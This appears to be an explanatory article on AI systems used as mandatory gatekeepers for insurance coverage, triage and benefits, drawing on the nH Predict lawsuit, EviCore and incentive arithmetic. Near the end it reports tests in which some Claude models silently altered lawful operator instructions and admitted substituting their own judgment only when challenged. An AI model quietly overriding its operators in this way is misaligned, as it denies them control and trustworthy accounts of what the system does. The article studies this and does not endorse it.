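# AI systems as mandatory gatekeepers to human services

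## What a mandatory AI gatekeeper is

A mandatory AI gatekeeper is an automated system that a person must pass before a human professional will deal with their case. Health insurers use these systems to decide whether to pay for treatment, health services to sort patients by urgency, and public agencies to receive and assess benefit claims. Doctors, nurses and clerks acted as gatekeepers long before AI, and software now does a growing part of this work.

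Carol Clemens, a Minnesota woman, encountered such a gatekeeper in 2023, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that she and seven other plaintiffs filed against UnitedHealth Group. She had a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. In early December she collapsed from methemoglobinemia, a condition in which the blood carries too little oxygen. After about two weeks in hospital she moved to a skilled nursing facility, where her doctor prescribed speech, occupational and physical therapy until about January 18. On December 28, about ten days into her stay, the insurer told her that coverage would end on January 2. She appealed to Livanta, an outside organization that reviews such decisions under Medicare rules. Livanta rejected her appeal the next day, finding the care not medically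 necessary. According to the complaint, she could not eat solid food, walk without help or say more than a few words. She went home on January 3, fell on January 6 and was in the emergency room with a severe brain bleed on January 9.

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict, a model from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, replaced medical judgment in cases like Clemens's. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the notice and the roughly ten days. It denies that AI replaced medical professionals, that the end of coverage forced Clemens home, and that an early discharge caused her fall. Clemens has since died, and her estate is continuing her claim.

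Much of this dispute is about whether nH Predict is a gatekeeper at all. That depends on what happens when staff disagree with its output, not on how the company describes it. Staff can disagree with an optional adviser and carry on, but with a gatekeeper the case stops until the system approves it. A company spokesman told Brown (2023) that UnitedHealthcare uses the tool only as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage determinations, which would make it an adviser. The complaint alleges that managers held nursing-facility stays to within 1% of the days the model projected and disciplined staff who departed from it. UnitedHealth denies this. If the allegation is true, the tool worked as a gatekeeper.

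### Degrees of compulsion

A gatekeeper is most plainly mandatory when a rule requires people to go through it. Under prior authorization, a payer covers a treatment only if it has approved the treatment in advance. British patients need a family doctor's referral to see most specialists, except in emergencies. If an AI system takes over such a role, people must then go through that system.

A gate can also be compulsory by default. Other routes are allowed, but people reach the gate unless they take steps to avoid it, and few do. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studied low-income members of Medicare's drug program, whom the government often assigns to a random plan if they do not choose one. The plans differed in which drugs needed authorization, and 91% of the people in the study stayed in their assigned plan, so for most of them chance determined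 whether a given drug needed authorization. A telephone line that starts with an automated agent works in much the same way if callers do not know how to get past it.

A system can also compel people by exhaustion, when a human route exists but is too slow or too well hidden to use. Medicare Advantage appeals have five stages, and the complaint says that reaching the last often takes years. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, won an appeal on September 27, 2023, but says she had received a second denial letter the day before. The plaintiffs call this a policy of wearing patients down, and UnitedHealth denies it. A right of appeal is therefore weaker than an exit path, a guaranteed way to leave the automated system and reach a human, though even an exit path helps only people who can find it in time.

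An insurer's gate is also less compulsory for patients with money. It controls payment, so those who can pay for treatment themselves can go around it. The family of Gene Lokken, the first-named plaintiff, reportedly paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for a year to keep him in a nursing facility. Frank Perry went home; according to the complaint, he could not afford to pay.

### From request to decision

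Most gates follow the same steps. A patient, doctor or claimant submits a request. The gate extracts facts from it, such as a diagnosis, a symptom or an income figure, and applies a rule or computes a score. It then approves the case, diverts it elsewhere or refuses it. A human may or may not look at the case along the way.

Brot and colleagues describe the paper version for prescription drugs. The doctor answers yes-or-no questions about why the patient needs the drug and what the patient has tried before, and attaches records. An administrator at the insurer reads the form and replies, generally within one to five business days. In an AI version, software can do the reading, the scoring or both. According to the complaint, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then produces an expected length of stay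 and a discharge date. UnitedHealth disputes this description. An error can enter at any step. For example, a sound rule can give the wrong answer if the software missed a line in the therapist's notes during extraction.

Two types of error matter to the person seeking a service: wrongful refusal, which turns away someone who was entitled to the service or needed it, and wrongful admission, which lets through someone who was not entitled to it or did not need it. A gatekeeper with imperfect information cannot eliminate both. Moving the threshold, the score at which the system switches from letting cases through to refusing or diverting them, makes one type of error less common and the other more common.

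A little arithmetic makes the trade clearer. Suppose the score p is an accurate estimate of the probability that the person is entitled to the service. Let R be the harm of a wrongful refusal and A the harm of a wrongful admission. Refusing the case has an expected cost of p × R, and approving it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. Approval is the better choice when

p > A / (A + R).

If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful admission, the threshold for admission is 0.2. If the institution reverses those weights, the threshold is 0.8. The same model, with the same accuracy, would then refuse everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8, all of whom the lower threshold would admit. Accuracy alone is therefore a rather poor guide to how a gate treats people, because someone also has to choose how to weigh the two errors.

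That someone normally acts for the gatekeeper's principal, the party on whose behalf it works. Wrongful admissions mostly hurt the institution, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the patient or claimant. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) points out that Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed sum per member, so if an insurer approves no services in a month, the whole payment is profit. Institutions also tend to pursue a proxy objective, a measurable quantity such as money saved or calls closed that stands in for what the service is meant to achieve. A proxy can mislead even when it is chosen with good intentions. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (KFF, 2026) cites a study of algorithms that used past health costs as a proxy for medical need. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs were often lower because they had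 less access to care. The central question is whether a gatekeeper that an institution chooses and pays for can still serve the people who must go through it.

Both errors assume there is a right answer, but in medicine there may not be a clear one. Medicare pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", a standard known as medical necessity. Ziegler notes that neither Congress nor the health department has issued a binding definition. Critics say this makes coverage inconsistent. Defenders reply that patients differ and medical knowledge changes, and scholars have found that access to care suffered where private insurers wrote tighter rules. Two competent doctors can therefore disagree about whether a refusal was wrongful, so any figure for a gatekeeper's accuracy depends on whose judgment is treated as correct.

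### Gates before AI

The family doctor is the oldest of the gatekeepers in use today. *Striving towards integrated people-centred health services*, an account of the Australian system, traces the role to an 1858 British compromise that joined three branches of medical practice in one profession. It also describes the family doctor as a broker who helps patients find their way among specialists, which a gatekeeper that only approves or refuses access does not do.

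Insurers came to gatekeeping later and with some reluctance. The Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989) reports that few Americans had anything like modern health insurance before the 1930s and that actuaries doubted medical care was an insurable risk. An insured event should not be something the customer wants or can control. Early plans often held costs down by excluding whole categories of care, which required no judgment about individual patients. When Medicare began in the 1960s, the insurers that processed its claims largely deferred to the treating doctor. According to Ziegler, this changed as costs soared and studies showed that doctors, who earned more by doing more, were ordering unneeded services. Congress introduced fixed payments per member partly to give insurers a reason to police care. By 1989, an outside reviewer accountable to the payer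 might review in advance decisions that had once been "the exclusive province of the doctor and patient". In the Institute of Medicine's example, Greta Harrison's employer's arrangements require her to call an 800 number before her doctor may go ahead with her gallbladder operation.

Harrison's call notified the organization that managed the use of care for her employer. In public benefits, the gatekeeper was more often an official with a file and wide discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch student grants office before computers. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were doing, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for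 his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, and the office had to standardize each step before automating it. Bovens and Zouridis argue that, across such agencies, much of the discretion passed from officials to the people who designed the software.

### What AI changes

The cost of each decision used to limit where gates made sense. When Brot and colleagues simulated extending prior authorization to every drug that did not yet have it, the added paperwork cost more than the restrictions saved. AI lowers the cost of each decision, so gates could spread to services where human review would never have paid for itself. In a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states reported by KFF, 84% already used AI or machine learning for tasks that include prior authorization.

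AI also reduces the work of making requests, since doctors can now use generative AI to prepare them. According to Brot and colleagues, an authorization form is valuable partly because it takes effort. A doctor who bothers to fill it in signals a belief that the patient needs the drug, and that signal is lost if the form takes no effort.

Fast automated decisions help patients whose approval was never in doubt, but they also let an institution refuse more people than any office of human reviewers could. Even simple automation can make this possible. KFF describes a US Labor Department case, since settled, against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without evaluating whether each was medically necessary.

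The Dutch officials erred in different directions, so a student who did badly with one might have done better with another. Software repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same situation. That also makes the mistake easier to correct, because one repair fixes it for all of them, provided somebody notices it.

Opacity is harder to judge, because human officials did not always give their reasons either, but a model adds commercial secrecy. The plaintiffs in the Clemens suit allege that staff refused to release nH Predict reports, saying they were proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

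### The case for gates

There are good reasons to have gatekeepers. Specialists' time is scarce, and a patient who sees a specialist without needing to takes an appointment from somebody else. Unnecessary treatment wastes money and can do harm. Patients are also poorly placed to judge what a specialist offers them. *Shared decision making between patient and GP about referrals from primary care* argues on economic grounds that family doctors, who usually know more about the options than their patients do, limit specialists' ability to create demand for their own services.

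The evidence on family doctors as gatekeepers is favorable on cost and weaker on health. *Gatekeeping or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems?* (Ntais, Kontodimopoulos and Talias, 2024) summarizes a systematic review of 25 studies that linked gatekeeping to lower use of services, lower spending and more appropriate referrals. However, patients were less satisfied, and one study found lower cancer survival. Some researchers argue that gatekeeping shortens the wait for specialists, which is plausible but not well established. When one large group practice loosened its gatekeeping, average visits to specialists stayed the same, but visits rose among chronically ill children, who are among the patients gatekeeping should least hold back.

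Brot and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because random assignment to plans lets them separate the effect of the gate from differences between patients. Prior authorization cut use of the restricted drugs by 26.9%. It reduced drug spending by $96 per person per year and added about $10 in paperwork costs, for a net saving of roughly $86. About half of the patients it deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The estimates of the health effects were too imprecise to show whether patients ended up better or worse off.

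Whether the $86 outweighed the harm depends on which patients the gate turned away. If it deterred only those who valued the drugs least, Brot and colleagues estimate that the lost drugs were worth about $56 per person per year, so the gate did more good than harm. If it deterred patients at random, the lost drugs were worth about $207, and the gate did more harm than good. These estimates are based on what patients would pay, which is an unreliable measure of medical benefit, but they show how much depends on sorting people well.

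Gates may sort cases better when professionals, rather than claimants, have to pass them. Brot and colleagues observe that reviews aimed at doctors and hospitals have often done well in recent studies, while hurdles aimed at claimants have tended to screen out people who would have benefited a great deal. They attribute the difference to the fact that experts must provide relevant information on an authorization form, whereas many hurdles for claimants screen only through the burden they impose.

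AI gatekeepers are now used mainly in three places. A payer gate determines whether an insurer or public program will fund a treatment, and the patient usually has a doctor who has already examined them and can object. A triage gate sorts people by urgency and the kind of help they need, often before any clinician has seen them, so it depends heavily on how well they describe their symptoms. An agency gate receives benefit claims and checks eligibility, and many claimants have no professional to help them.

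## Whose goals the gatekeeper serves

Insurers, health services and public agencies choose their own gatekeepers, and these organizations' goals can shape the software through what a model learns to predict, the threshold, the vendor's contract and, in a language model, the written instructions.

Developers can train a model to predict only what past records contain, such as the number of days patients spent in a nursing facility. Those numbers reflect how long patients needed care, but also how long insurers were willing to pay and how much facilities earned by keeping them. Even an accurate prediction can do harm if an insurer uses it as a limit. If a model correctly predicts the median stay for a certain kind of patient, about half of those patients would stay longer, so an insurer that stops paying on the predicted day cuts their stays short.

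The gatekeeper's threshold reflects how the institution weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful admissions. In *The AIgorithm That Said No*, Dinerstein (2026) accepts that an insurer may lawfully start by refusing too many requests, as long as someone then reviews each case properly. If the insurer refuses too many because it knows most patients will not appeal, Dinerstein calls this bad faith rather than a statistical problem.

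A contract can encourage refusals even if no one at the institution asks for them. Vendors that earn more when their customers spend less, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, have a reason to build and tune their products to reduce that spending. An agency creates a similar incentive when it judges its AI telephone agent by the containment rate, the share of contacts closed without a human taking over.

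Language models are the easiest to redirect, because operators steer them with instructions in ordinary language that users normally do not see. An insurer could add a sentence telling its bot not to mention appeals unless the patient asks. That would take minutes and require no retraining.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known demonstration of a bad training target is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019). They examined software that a large US hospital used to select patients with complex illnesses for a program of extra care. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's health costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more, and had left race out of the inputs.

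The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with measures of their health. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year, so the software rated them as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff, but would have made up 46.5% if the software had treated equally sick patients equally.

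The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would have revealed little wrong. The harm could occur without anyone intending it. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the disparity fell by 84%.

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) find the same weakness in how developers train language models. In *Alignment Plausibility*, they point out that the ratings and reward scores used in training are proxies for what developers want to teach. Models still flatter users, for example, even though their developers have committed to preventing it. Williams and colleagues argue that developers of health systems should state the intended values explicitly, so that clinicians, regulators and users can dispute them.

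### What a refusal saves

A payer's financial incentive is simple enough to write down. Suppose a service costs c. Patients appeal a refusal with probability a, their appeals succeed with probability r, and each appeal costs the payer k to handle. The payer ends up funding the service only if the patient appeals and wins, which happens with probability ar. A refusal therefore saves the payer, on average,

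c(1 − ar) − ak.

For skilled nursing stays in Medicare Advantage, a is about 0.18 and r about 0.95, so the payer keeps about 83% of c before handling costs. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) also reports a and r for two more expensive kinds of facility, and what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023. The last two columns below apply the formula to those figures, leaving out handling costs. Private insurers may pay different prices.

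| Facility | Cost of a stay | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Share of cost kept | Average saving per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 36% | 36% | 87% | $37,400 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | $24,000 | 31% | 43% | 87% | $20,800 |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 18% | 95% | 83% | $13,300 |

The cost of handling appeals makes little difference at these rates, because an appeal over a nursing stay would have to cost the insurer about $74,000 to wipe out the average saving. The low appeal rate matters far more. If every refused patient appealed and 95% still won, the insurer would save only 5% of the cost of care, or $800 per refusal on average, and would lose money if handling each appeal cost more than that.

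The formula also counts every successful appeal as restoring the whole service. Some reversals are only partial, so refusing is more profitable than the table shows. A first refusal also delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF, and many patients owe a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

The formula does not include whether the patient was entitled to the care. An insurer that followed it alone would refuse everyone. Yet Medicare Advantage insurers refused only 12% of requests for skilled nursing stays, and KFF's earlier analysis put the rate for all services below 8%, so something other than the formula must be limiting refusals.

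They refused a much higher share of requests for the expensive facilities: 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% for long-term care hospitals. This fits the financial incentive, since refusing a more expensive stay saves more. But the refusals may also have been justified, since patients who do not need such intensive care can often go somewhere cheaper, and appeals over these facilities succeeded much less often than appeals over nursing stays. Refusal rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

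### When refusing stops paying

Several costs are missing from the formula. If a refusal stands, the payer may have to fund substitute care, at cost s, and later hospital stays, with an expected extra cost of h. It may also lose money through quality ratings, penalties and damage to its reputation, with an expected cost of q. The average saving then becomes

(1 − ar)(c − s − h) − ak − q.

Some invented numbers show when this turns negative. If the insurer pays $3,000 for home care instead of $16,000 for the nursing stay, spends $500 on each appeal and loses nothing through q, refusing the stay saves money unless h exceeds about $12,900. If a hospital stay costs $20,000, the refusal would have to raise the patient's chance of needing one by about 64 percentage points to lose the insurer money. Refusing a $500 drug, leaving aside appeals and substitutes, loses money if it raises the chance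 of the same hospital stay by more than 2.5 percentage points.

An insurer that covers hospital care therefore has a strong reason to approve cheap treatments that keep people out of hospital, but a much weaker one to approve expensive rehabilitation. The strong reason disappears if somebody else pays the later bill. A plan that covers only drugs never pays for the hospital stay, and a member harmed this year may have a different insurer next year.

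Some evidence on h exists for nH Predict, the model in the Clemens suit. Dinerstein summarizes a peer-reviewed study finding that the algorithm cut coverage of care after hospital stays by 13%. Patients were about as likely to enter a nursing facility as before, but the share staying longer than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, a drop of 56%. The cuts were larger at for-profit facilities, which have more reason to prolong stays, and the study found no increase in deaths or readmissions. If this is right, the algorithm mostly removed low-value care, and the prospect of later hospital bills gave insurers little reason to limit the cuts. However, deaths and readmissions are crude measures. They miss patients who go home unable to walk without help but neither die nor return to hospital.

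Medicare gives each plan a star rating and pays highly rated plans more. If a patient keeps appealing, the case goes from the insurer to an independent reviewer, and a ruling against the insurer hurts the plan's rating. KFF suggests this may be one reason insurers reverse so many refusals on first appeal. An insurer can refuse, then give way to patients who appeal. The rating therefore discourages insurers from fighting patients who keep appealing, but does nothing about refusals that nobody contests.

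Penalties and reputation work only if outsiders can see what the insurer does. If a regulator detects one wrongful refusal in a hundred, the fine for each detected case would have to be about $1.3 million to cancel the $13,300 saving on a nursing stay. Customers can't easily punish insurers either, because Medicare Advantage insurers do not yet have to report refusals for each type of service, so families cannot compare how often plans refuse nursing care. The Medicare agency began a pilot this year and expects to require the data from 2027, but KFF expects that they won't be available for several years.

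### Errors the payer never hears about

When a patient is wrongly admitted, the payer receives a bill, and an auditor can compare it with the medical records and conclude that the patient did not need the care. A patient who is wrongly refused may pay privately, depend on relatives, go without or die, and in each case the payer's accounts show money saved. A later hospital bill might reveal the mistake, but only if someone looks for a link to the earlier refusal.

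Out of 1,000 refused nursing stays, about 180 lead to an appeal, and 171 of those appeals succeed. The insurer doesn't learn whether the other 820 refusals were wrongful. Even if every appeal decision was correct, the true share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere between 17% and 99%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the insurer cannot narrow the range from its own records.

Lopsided feedback can distort a model even when the insurer wants it to be fair. If developers retrain the model on past decisions and count every uncontested refusal as correct, it learns to keep refusing the kinds of people who do not appeal. Trying to lower the overturn rate can make this worse, because the easiest way to do it is to approve the people who are likely to appeal and win, and keep refusing everyone else. The statistics would improve, but the patients still refused would be those too ill, isolated or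 poorly informed to object.

### Rules for language models

Language models can also explain a decision or fail to explain it. Their developers publish rules for how a model should treat its operator (the organization that deploys it) and its user (the person who talks to it). When an insurer uses a model as a gatekeeper, the insurer is the operator and the patient is the user.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Operators, which OpenAI calls developers, may confine a model to certain topics, give it a persona or have it steer customers toward their own products. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about these instructions and that their goals "may not align with the developer's goals".

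OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organized it around five values, including honesty and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), operators direct applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the operators. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and offer little help with hard cases.

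Under the 2025 version, the model should not lie to users or withhold information that would materially change their understanding, unless an operator explicitly instructs it to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells a bot named Fred to conceal which model it runs on. When a user asks directly, the approved answer is that Fred is not sure. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) similarly described truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override.

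Taken literally, these rules would let an insurer forbid its bot to mention the right to appeal. Other rules might prevent this, since models must operate within the law and OpenAI promises not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), customers who break the company's rules can lose access to its models, but only after a violation has happened and someone has noticed it.

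OpenAI gives operators so much freedom because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". That reasoning doesn't suit mandatory gatekeepers, because a patient waiting for a decision on a nursing stay can't switch insurers the way a shopper who dislikes a store's chatbot can switch stores. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information only in its own consumer products, and encourages operators to offer the same. It notes that users can always turn to those products, but although a patient could ask ChatGPT how to appeal, ChatGPT cannot approve the nursing stay.

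Anthropic's rules give users more protections that an operator cannot remove. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the company's final authority on how its Claude models should behave. It counts Anthropic, operators and users as principals, so it includes the person seeking the service. Operators may restrict what Claude does, and Claude should generally follow a restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. But operators may not turn Claude against the users it is talking to. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It should also refer them to emergency services when life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

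Such a rule would protect a patient from a bot that falsely says no appeal exists, but it would still allow a refusal, since controlling costs is a legitimate business reason. Telling people to seek help elsewhere is useful only if they can get it elsewhere, which requires an exit path when the gatekeeper is mandatory.

### How models behave in tests

Published rules describe what developers intend, and both companies admit that their models do not always follow them. The experiments closest to gatekeeping test how models handle conflicting instructions or whether they obey a business, not how they act when an insurer's interests conflict with a patient's.

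*Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives an example in which the operator required replies only in English, while the user demanded French. The model wrote a long passage in French before drifting into English. When the researchers swapped the two languages, it wrote in French again, this time following the operator instead of the user, so the operator's higher rank did not reliably decide the outcome. These are single examples about a trivial matter, but such unreliability could also hurt patients, because a model might similarly fail to follow an operator's instruction to offer every caller a human.

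AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 prompts each to test whether they carry out lawful business instructions or quietly weaken them. Claude Opus 5.5 altered the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The gap was wider in healthcare operations, at 65.4% for the two Claude models and 5.9% for the rest, though each of the 12 business areas had only about a dozen prompts.

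These tasks involved no patients, so they show only how far a business can rely on a model to obey it. Most of the models nearly always did, and a gatekeeper built on one of them would probably follow an insurer's lawful instructions closely. Silent changes like Claude's are a poor form of protection for patients, because neither the insurer nor the patient knows which rules the system is applying. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's alterations, Claude admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment, but such admissions help only someone who already suspects a change.

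*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of scenarios that OpenAI uses to test its own models, and OpenAI reports broad improvement over time. However, following the Model Spec includes obeying operators, so a model could score well and still leave a patient uninformed because an insurer told it to.

### Ordinary incentives or an alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One could argue that gatekeepers have little to do with it. An insurer that wants to spend less buys software to help it do so, and the software works as intended. The insurer could have given clerks the same orders. Dinerstein takes a similar view of the nH Predict case, in which the plaintiffs have shifted their emphasis from the algorithm to the lack of human oversight. On this view, the failure is institutional, because people built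 the system, adjusted its incentives and decided how closely to supervise it.

Much of this is right. A model that perfectly followed its operator's wishes would not help a patient the operator wanted to refuse, and it might refuse that patient more efficiently. The payer's formula is the same whether a clerk or a model makes the decision, and training the model better cannot change who pays for a nursing stay.

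But the argument assumes that the software does what the institution wants, and in the case studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, it did not. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care, but the software passed over many of them because it was predicting something else. That is an alignment failure even by a narrow definition. It would also be one if managers asked only for fewer overturned decisions and the model learned to refuse people who are unlikely to appeal. Williams and colleagues use a broader definition that includes commercial goals. They argue that a chatbot that gives mental health support can never be psychologically safe if it is designed mainly to keep users engaged, however many safeguards its developer adds. A triage bot designed mainly to end calls might have a similar defect.

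One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the institution would approve of the system's behavior if it fully understood it. If it would, the remedy lies in laws and payment rules; otherwise, the model needs fixing. Outsiders cannot yet answer this for nH Predict because, as Dinerstein notes, they cannot see what the model optimizes or the data used to validate it.

When the gatekeeper is a language model, its developer also influences whose goals it serves. An insurer may tell a staff nurse which services a plan covers, but it cannot properly order the nurse to lie to patients about their right to appeal. Whether a model has similar limits depends largely on how its developer trains it. A model with such limits need not be the patient's advocate. Insurers also have duties to the taxpayers and members who fund a plan, and approving every request would serve those people badly.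 The model could apply the coverage rules strictly and still tell patients what it decided, what evidence was missing and how to appeal.

That honesty would cost the insurer money. If it raised the appeal rate for nursing stays from 18% to 50%, and patients still won 95% of appeals, the average saving from a refusal would fall from about $13,300 to $8,400. So insurers have a financial reason to leave out such explanations unless a developer or regulator insists on them.

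## How prior-authorization algorithms decide

A request for treatment passes through several steps before the patient gets an answer. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum (2024) followed one request in an investigation of EviCore, a Cigna-owned company that insurers hire to handle prior authorization for about 100 million people.

Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old from Ohio, became so short of breath in the fall of 2021 that he could sleep only sitting up. An ultrasound showed that his heart was struggling to pump blood. His doctor asked to insert a catheter to see whether his arteries were blocked.

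The doctor's office starts the process by entering the patient's details and attaching records. EviCore says it refuses requests most often because information is missing. Information can also go missing after the office sends it. A lawsuit against Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, alleged that it had set its fax machines to accept only 5 to 10 pages, then refused longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied this and settled for $13 million in 2022.

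The payer then needs facts it can compare with its coverage criteria. A form with fixed answers supplies them directly. If the doctor has sent notes, a person or a program must find the relevant facts in them, such as what an earlier scan showed or whether the patient has chest pain.

EviCore's algorithm can approve a request immediately if the facts look good enough. It sends doubtful requests to nurses and doctors, who consult the company's guidelines, and only a doctor can deny one.

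A few days after the request, Cupp received a letter from his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, calling the procedure "not medically necessary". One sentence in 8-point type disclosed EviCore's role. His doctor asked again and was refused again, then ordered a nuclear stress test, which shows how well blood flows through the heart. EviCore approved that test, which costs about $315, compared with about $3,500 for the catheter exam. The results were worse than the ultrasound had suggested, but Cupp died of cardiac arrest the night after the test, before he learned of them.

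### Why medical necessity resists rules

ProPublica asked four cardiology experts whether Cupp had needed the catheter exam. They disagreed, even though they all knew far more about him than a form would hold. Three considered the exam appropriate, and one of them cited his diabetes, his weight and signs of an earlier heart attack. The fourth would have started with the stress test because Cupp had not complained of chest pain.

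The legal standard for a nursing stay leaves similar room for disagreement. Medicare covers the stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and the care "as a practical matter can only be provided in a skilled nursing facility". A program can count therapy sessions fairly easily, but a rule for "as a practical matter" is much harder to write. Two women of the same age with the same hip repair may differ on this test because one lives on the ground floor with a healthy husband and the other lives alone up three flights of stairs. A rule could include stairs and husbands, but it would then also have to cover whether the husband can lift his wife, whether he works nights, and so on.

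Insurers can make the standard easier to automate by adding their own requirements, such as an X-ray before any MRI. Reviewers can then apply the standard more consistently, but patients who meet Medicare's rules may not meet the insurer's.

### Matching rules

The simplest tools check codes and answers on a form against a list. Given a diagnosis and a requested procedure, they report whether the two match. Cigna used such a system to flag tests that did not fit a patient's diagnosis, and its doctors then signed refusals without opening the records, according to former employees who spoke to ProPublica.

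Rule matching goes wrong when the rule is bad or the patient is unusual. A 2018 federal audit found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate refusals for 30 patients because its cancer guidelines were out of date. In a 2023 academic study, five medical experts reviewed EviCore's guidelines for imaging the lower spine, and two recommended not using them at all. In such cases the software may apply the rule correctly, but anyone allowed to read the rule can find the fault in it.

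### Forecasting from past patients

Prediction tools compare a new patient with earlier ones. The best known, nH Predict, uses facts such as age and diagnosis, according to the complaint in the Clemens suit. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates the patient's length of stay, expected improvement, therapy needs, risk of returning to hospital and need for help after discharge, and shows where similar patients went next.

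These forecasts can help a family arrange care or install a handrail before a patient comes home. But they predict an average, and an individual patient may need a longer or shorter stay. Let Y be the number of days a patient needs and X the facts given to the model. The most accurate forecast, judged by squared error, is E[Y | X], the average need among patients who share those facts. Coverage depends on Y, which also reflects everything the model was not given, such as an infection in the second week.

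The forecast also goes out of date as patients leave. Suppose that among patients with the same X, a quarter need 10 days, half need 17 and a quarter need 30. The average is 18.5 days, which is a good initial forecast. By day 19, only the patients who need 30 days remain, so the right forecast is now E[Y | X, Y > 18] = 30. Ending coverage on the original date would be too early for all of them.

UnitedHealth says that about 1,500 naviHealth care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. They may approve more days but may not refuse them. If a coordinator cannot tell whether the care is still necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, reviews the case. According to the company, the medical directors decide whether to end coverage by applying Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the nH Predict algorithm.

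Even on this account, the forecast can influence when coverage ends. Coordinators use it to help set the date of the next review, although the company says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgment. A medical director can refuse more days only if a coordinator refers the case, which happens at these reviews. A borderline patient with a 14-day forecast may therefore be refused more days a week earlier than an identical patient with a 21-day forecast, even if the medical director never sees either number.

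The study Dinerstein summarizes found far fewer long stays, which is consistent with this mechanism. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth also held its staff to the forecast, which the company denies. If it did, the effect would be stronger.

### Reading records with language models

A language model can compare the patient's notes with the written criteria and list which criteria the patient meets, with the passage that supports each one. This addresses a weakness of rule matching, which can't use a therapist's remark that a patient "gets dizzy on the stairs" because the remark has no billing code. A model could also detect a missing test result and send the doctor a request for it before anyone refuses authorization.

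Language models can misread, however, and coverage criteria are usually structured so that these mistakes hurt qualified patients more often than they help unqualified ones. Suppose approval requires six facts, and the model judges each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. The model judges all six correctly for about 89% of the patients who meet them (0.98⁶), so it fails to recognize the other 11%. It wrongly approves a patient who meets only five if it misjudges the missing fact and reads the other five correctly, which happens about 1.8% of the time. The model is therefore about six times as likely to err against a qualified patient as in favor of one who misses a single fact. These errors only delay approval if a careful human checks every case the model does not approve, but they become refusals if the reviewer simply accepts the model's summary.

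Some errors come from the doctor's notes rather than from how the model reads them. Doctors copy old text forward and leave out what seems obvious, so a record that does not mention chest pain may mean that the patient had none or that nobody wrote it down. A model that treats both cases as no chest pain will deny some patients care because their doctors did not record the symptom.

Accuracy figures for prior-authorization models can be misleading. Medicare Advantage insurers refuse fewer than 8% of all requests, so a program that approved everything would agree with them more than 92% of the time. A useful test reports errors separately for patients who qualified and those who did not. It also judges the model against a more reliable standard than the insurer's past decisions, which include wrongful refusals.

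### A threshold that moves

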